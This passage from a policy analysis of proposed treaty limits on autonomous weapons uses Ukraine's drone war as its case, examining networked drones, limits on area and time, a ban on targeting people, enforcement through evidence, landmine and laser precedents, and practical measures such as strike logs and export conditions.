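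Most of the proposed limits would barely hinder a turret that shoots down Shaheds, because a Shahed is military by nature and the gun stays in one place and has a short range. A cap on the number of engagements would be harmful, though, since a turret that had reached it would have to let the next Shahed through. States could exempt defence against uncrewed weapons from the cap, as long as the gun cannot fire by itself at people or vehicles.

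### Groups and networks of drones

Earlier Geneva drafts required a weapon's components to be "functionally integrated". The adopted text requires only that they be "operating together". In den Bosch said the new words convey the same meaning, but the international lawyer Aurel Sari doubts this in his EJIL: Talk! article. Under the old wording, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not be part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording may cover much looser networks, in which one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and a third machine attacks, with the roles changing between strikes.

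Ukraine already has most of the components of such a network. Its Avengers software marks targets in video from one drone, and a different drone may carry out the attack. A person currently stands between the two. If an army removed that person, the two drones together would be autonomous, though neither would be on its own. It seems right for the definition to cover this, since an army could otherwise avoid the rules by spreading the functions over several machines. Sari notes that, awkwardly, equipment that is not itself a weapon might then need an Article 36 review merely because it *may* contribute to an autonomous attack.

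A person chooses the target and Swarmer's software decides only which drone strikes first, so on the chair's reading the software probably falls outside the proposed limits. The ICRC (2026) argues that more complex groups of drones can behave in ways that nobody programmed and that commanders could predict only through probabilities. It concludes that swarms based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

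If that argument rests on probability alone, it would also apply to artillery. Shells land according to a probability distribution too, but the gun crew knows the distribution and has chosen its centre. The ICRC's concern applies much better to a group of drones that change one another's behaviour in untested ways. Three drones with a fixed rule about who goes first are predictable, but the V2U group that reportedly left its planned route in May 2025 may not have been, unless an operator redirected it.

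### The petrol station and the tests

Most of the proposed limits would not clearly have prevented the strike in Zaporizhzhia. The ban on targeting people would not apply if the Molniya's software was looking for propane tanks, since the three people who died were not its targets. Limits on the area of operation and the number of strikes might not have helped either, because the planners had sent the drone to a single petrol station and it could explode only once. A time limit of a few minutes would have ruled out the mission, but one of an hour would not.

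The restriction to objects that are military by nature would have forbidden the attack on the petrol station, because a petrol station can become a military objective through its use but is not one by nature. This would be true regardless of whether the Russian army bought fuel there, how well the software recognised tanks, or what intelligence the planners had.

The ICRC defends this restriction on the grounds that other objects, unlike tanks, can change status while the weapon is on its way. A bus that carried troops in the morning may be carrying only civilians when the drone arrives. The ICRC therefore argues that when commanders activate the weapon, they must judge every possible strike for the whole area and period in which it is active, and allow for changes they could reasonably foresee. It compares this to the use of mines, where several legal duties apply from the moment a mine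 is laid.

Whether Ukraine's tests in Crimea would comply with the proposed limits depends on their targets. A drone searching for a military radar would comply, but one searching for trucks would raise the question of what counts as a military truck. A truck built for an army is probably military by nature, but a hired truck is not, and the two can look the same from above. Treaty negotiators would have to settle this, because supply trucks are among the targets armies most want to attack with long-range autonomous drones.

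The restriction has a real military disadvantage. Both armies move soldiers and supplies in vans and private cars and on motorcycles, and autonomous drones could not attack any of these. Piloted drones still could, as they do now. This is a fairly convincing answer to the problem within the reach of a fibre-optic cable, but less so 100 km behind the front if an army has no Starlink.

### What limits on area and time achieve

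Limits on area and duration reduce the number of objects that the software can mistake for a target. As an invented example, suppose a drone flies at 60 km/h, its camera covers a strip 400 metres wide, and there are five civilian vehicles per square kilometre. In two minutes it searches 0.8 square kilometres and passes 4 civilian vehicles. In 20 minutes it searches 8 square kilometres and passes 40. If the software wrongly flags 1% of civilian vehicles and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 4% for two minutes and 33% for 20 minutes. A drone that found a genuine target early would stop searching, but the risk still grows quickly with time.

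A cap on the number of engagements per drone has no effect on a drone that destroys itself in its first attack, so the cap has to apply to the whole launch. If a commander released ten such drones for 20 minutes over ten separate areas, the drones would pass 400 civilian vehicles, and at least one false alarm would be almost certain.

The December 2025 draft named these limits but set no figures, and states would probably never agree on one figure for both deserts and cities. A treaty could instead require commanders to set and record the area, time and number for each mission. A commander could then at least be asked, for example, why a drone was searching a town for half an hour.

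### Whether armies could accept a ban on targeting people

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous attacks on people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. Those at risk include civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. An army that left no way to surrender could violate the rule against giving "no quarter", which forbids refusing to take prisoners. The ICRC also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Police may use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. A machine that attacks anyone matching a profile would be unlikely to meet that standard.

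A ban on autonomous attacks on people would restrict Ukraine more than the other proposed limits. Russian assault groups now often consist of two to four people on foot, so the ban would rule out autonomous attacks on the most common target. But recognition software performs worst on people, because it cannot reliably tell the two armies' soldiers apart, let alone fit soldiers from wounded ones. Most commanders do not yet trust software to attack people autonomously, so states may find it easier to accept a ban now than after the software improves.

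The proposed wording has a gap, because a drone that looks for motorcycles has an object as its target profile even though the attack is plainly aimed at the rider. Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature would close this gap. It would also be better to adopt the two rules together, because a soldier is not an object and a lawyer could otherwise dispute which rule applies.

### Updates, wreckage and civilian parts

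A drone with a camera, a computer and recognition software may need only an update to start attacking what it recognises. The capability test handles part of this problem, since the drone falls under the definition once a crew installs the update, but outsiders won't know about the installation. Restoring the December draft's rule on reviewing modifications would help with armies and manufacturers that mean to comply.

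Manufacturers could also build the drone so that it cannot attack until an operator has approved a target. Terminal guidance would still work, because the operator approves the target before the link fails. A determined army could remove the safeguard, but that would be a deliberate step, which prosecutors could use as evidence if they learned of it.

Proving who chose a target is harder, and will get harder still if Russia encrypts its drones' memory. Wreckage can show what the drone hit, where, and whether it had an antenna or a cable through which somebody could have stopped it, but it will seldom show whether a person approved the strike.

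States could write rules around facts that investigators can establish at the site of a strike. For example, if a rule allowed drones without a communications link to attack only objects that are military by nature, finding such a drone at a petrol station would give investigators most of the evidence they need to show a violation. The rule would need an exception for missiles that fly to fixed coordinates. Russia would presumably claim that exception, but recognition software on the drone's computer would be evidence against the claim. "Meaningful human control" is a more appealing standard, but investigators could not verify it by examining the site.

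Critics also argue that a ban is pointless because the parts are civilian. They are right that a treaty cannot remove cameras and small computers from the market, and export controls have not kept them out of Russian drones. But weapons treaties regularly ban a weapon without banning its parts. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids the use of chlorine as a weapon but leaves it legal for industry, and states have banned lasers designed to blind people while soldiers still use laser range-finders. Because the parts are widely available, violations are easy to commit and hard to prevent, so enforcement has to concentrate on the people who order and carry out attacks.

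### Restraint by a country at war

Ukraine would gain little military advantage from accepting limits that Russia ignores. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) uses the drone war to illustrate this kind of competitive pressure, since both sides rapidly increased drone production and use while diplomats discussed weapons governance. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking a limit whatever the other does, but both do better if they both keep it than if they both break it.

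Repetition can change this. Suppose that each month, both sides get 3 points if they both respect the limit and 1 point if they both violate it, while a side that violates it alone gets 4 and the other side gets 0. If each side responds to a violation by abandoning the limit for good, a cheater gains one point now and loses two in every later month. Restraint is then the better choice if each side values next month's result at least one third as much as this month's. But if violations take six months to detect, the cheater gains the extra point for six months, and each side has to value next month's result at least 83% as much as this month's. An army that fears losing the war this winter may give future months less weight than that.

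The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why detection matters so much for restraint between enemies. They are also based on the assumption that an army gains a lot by breaking the limit. But an army gains almost nothing from a drone that attacks buses by mistake, and much of Ukraine's caution came from false positives and one near miss with a Ukrainian soldier. Limits are most likely to survive in wartime if they also keep unreliable weapons away from an army's own troops.

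Russia's violations do not release Ukraine from its duty to spare civilians, but a new treaty could let a party suspend some limits on weapons aimed at soldiers and equipment when an enemy breaks them. That would make the treaty easier to join but weaken it in the wars where it matters most.

### Landmines and blinding lasers

The ICRC's phrase about presence, proximity or contact closely follows the 1997 mine ban treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The comparison is apt because a mine is a simple autonomous weapon that attacks whoever sets it off. More than 160 states have joined the treaty, though not Russia, China or the United States, and its parties have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines.

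Support for the ban fell in the countries closest to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. The treaty does not let a state complete its withdrawal while it is at war. None of these five countries was at war, but Ukraine was, and it announced a suspension instead, which the treaty does not provide for.

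The five European countries that gave up the complete ban on anti-personnel mines are still bound by an older CCW protocol, as are Russia and Ukraine. It allows these mines but regulates them in detail. For example, at least 90% of those scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. Mines without such mechanisms must be laid in marked areas that soldiers monitor. Russia has broken these rules in Ukraine by laying unmarked mines in fields and villages, so detailed regulation does not guarantee compliance either.

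This is probably the best argument for the two-tier approach. If states banned all autonomous weapons and a frightened government then left the treaty, no specific rules would still bind it. If states instead combined a ban on targeting people with separate rules on area, time and targets, preferably in separate instruments, a government could abandon one and keep the others.

The ban on blinding lasers has held up much better. The CCW parties adopted it in 1995, before armies had used such lasers on any scale, and Russia, China and the United States all joined. It has no inspections, and it worked largely because the weapons were not very useful. An army that can aim a laser at a soldier's eyes can usually shoot him. The protocol covers only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, which left armies free to use lasers for other purposes. Drone designers cannot separate the uses as clearly,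 because the same software can suggest a target or attack it. This helps explain why the Geneva experts chose to define autonomous weapons by capability.

Autonomous drones resemble mines more than lasers. They are cheap, they save soldiers, and armies are already using or testing them. A treaty without Russia and the United States might still influence manufacturers, banks and allies, as the mine ban did. Supporters can also start negotiations inside the CCW without consensus, as Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains. Under Article 8 of the Convention, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of the parties agree, the UN must convene a conference open to all states. A majority is 65 parties, and by August 66 had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Some of them might hesitate to use a procedure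 that Russia and the United States opposed.

### Piloted drones in Kherson

Requiring human control over every strike would not prevent the worst documented drone attacks on civilians, because human operators carried them out. In May 2025 the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine reported on attacks in the city of Kherson and nearby towns, which lie across the Dnipro river from Russian positions. Since July 2024, Russian drone operators had attacked people walking, cycling, waiting for buses and driving, as well as ambulances. Almost 150 people had been killed, according to official figures. The operators could see whom they were attacking on live video, and Russian Telegram channels published many of the recordings.

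The commission concluded that the attacks were war crimes and that the killings amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. In October 2025 it extended its findings to more than 300 km along the river, and found that the attacks had also driven people from their homes, which it classed as forcible transfer. Russia does not cooperate with the commission and denies targeting civilians.

These drones had a human in the loop in the fullest sense. Human approval protects civilians from a machine's mistakes and from changes that only a person would notice, but not from a pilot who wants to kill them or a commander who rewards killing them. None of the proposals in the table would have added to the law in Kherson, because attacking those people was already a crime.

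Human control still has value. The videos helped the commission show intent, and a pilot can refuse an order, report it or later testify about it. If Russia had sent autonomous drones into the same streets, programmed to attack anything that moved, there might have been no video, and nobody would have had to look at the victims. The people who gave the orders would have been just as guilty, but they would have needed fewer accomplices and left less evidence.

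### Measures that do not need a treaty

Logging is the easiest of the practical measures to adopt. A useful record would contain the image the operator saw, the time of approval, the operator's identity, the software version and the time the link failed. The ground station should store it, because the drone usually explodes. Ukrainian crews already upload strike videos to earn points, so the defence ministry could refuse points for any strike without a record of the approval. An army can falsify or withhold its logs, which makes them more useful for internal discipline than for proving an enemy's crimes. For autonomous drones, the log would have to include the limits the commander set before launch.

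Time-limited activation would make a drone stop looking for targets after a set period or outside a set area. The mine protocol shows that states can agree on such rules and even on failure rates. Deciding what the drone should do afterwards is harder. A drone that blows itself up over a town may kill someone, and one that lands intact gives the enemy its software. Disarming the warhead is usually the safest choice for civilians, though a drone falling on a crowd can still hurt people.

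Legal reviews would be much more useful if they included tests with civilian vehicles and people, at dusk and in snow, and reported the rate of false alarms. The ICRC wants testing in realistic and variable environments to remain part of the Geneva elements. Reviewers cannot keep up with every software update, so a state could review a drone thoroughly once and repeat only the false-alarm tests after each one. Governments will keep the details secret, but they could disclose whether a review took place.

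Conditions on exports and aid give outsiders the most influence over Ukraine, which depends on foreign money and components. Cluster munitions provide a good precedent. Before the United States supplied them in July 2023, Ukraine gave written assurances about their use, and its defence minister said publicly that Ukrainian forces would not fire them into cities and would record where they used them. Donors could ask for similar assurances that foreign-funded drones will not attack people without human approval, and that crews will use autonomous modes only away from civilians. The same terms could apply to models that companies train on Ukrainian data. The ICRC notes that the Arms Trade Treaty already covers trade in autonomous weapons and requires its parties to assess the risk of serious violations before exporting.

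Assurances of this kind bind only one side. Western governments have no comparable influence over Russia, whose main supplier of drone components is China. The conditions would also be hard to maintain during a Russian offensive if Ukraine found them a serious handicap. Donors should therefore ask for measures that would hinder Ukrainian forces little, such as logs, false-alarm tests and a ban on autonomous attacks on people, before they ask for anything that would keep drones on the ground.

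Rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when they may use force, can take effect within days. A commander can set a maximum distance for locking on to a target, require a clear picture of it, or limit the autonomous mode to a list of objects such as radars and tanks. Azov's rule that an operator must approve every strike is an order of this kind. Commanders can relax such orders just as quickly, and outsiders usually don't see them. Publishing the general limits but keeping distances and places secret would let Ukraine's allies notice if the policy changed.
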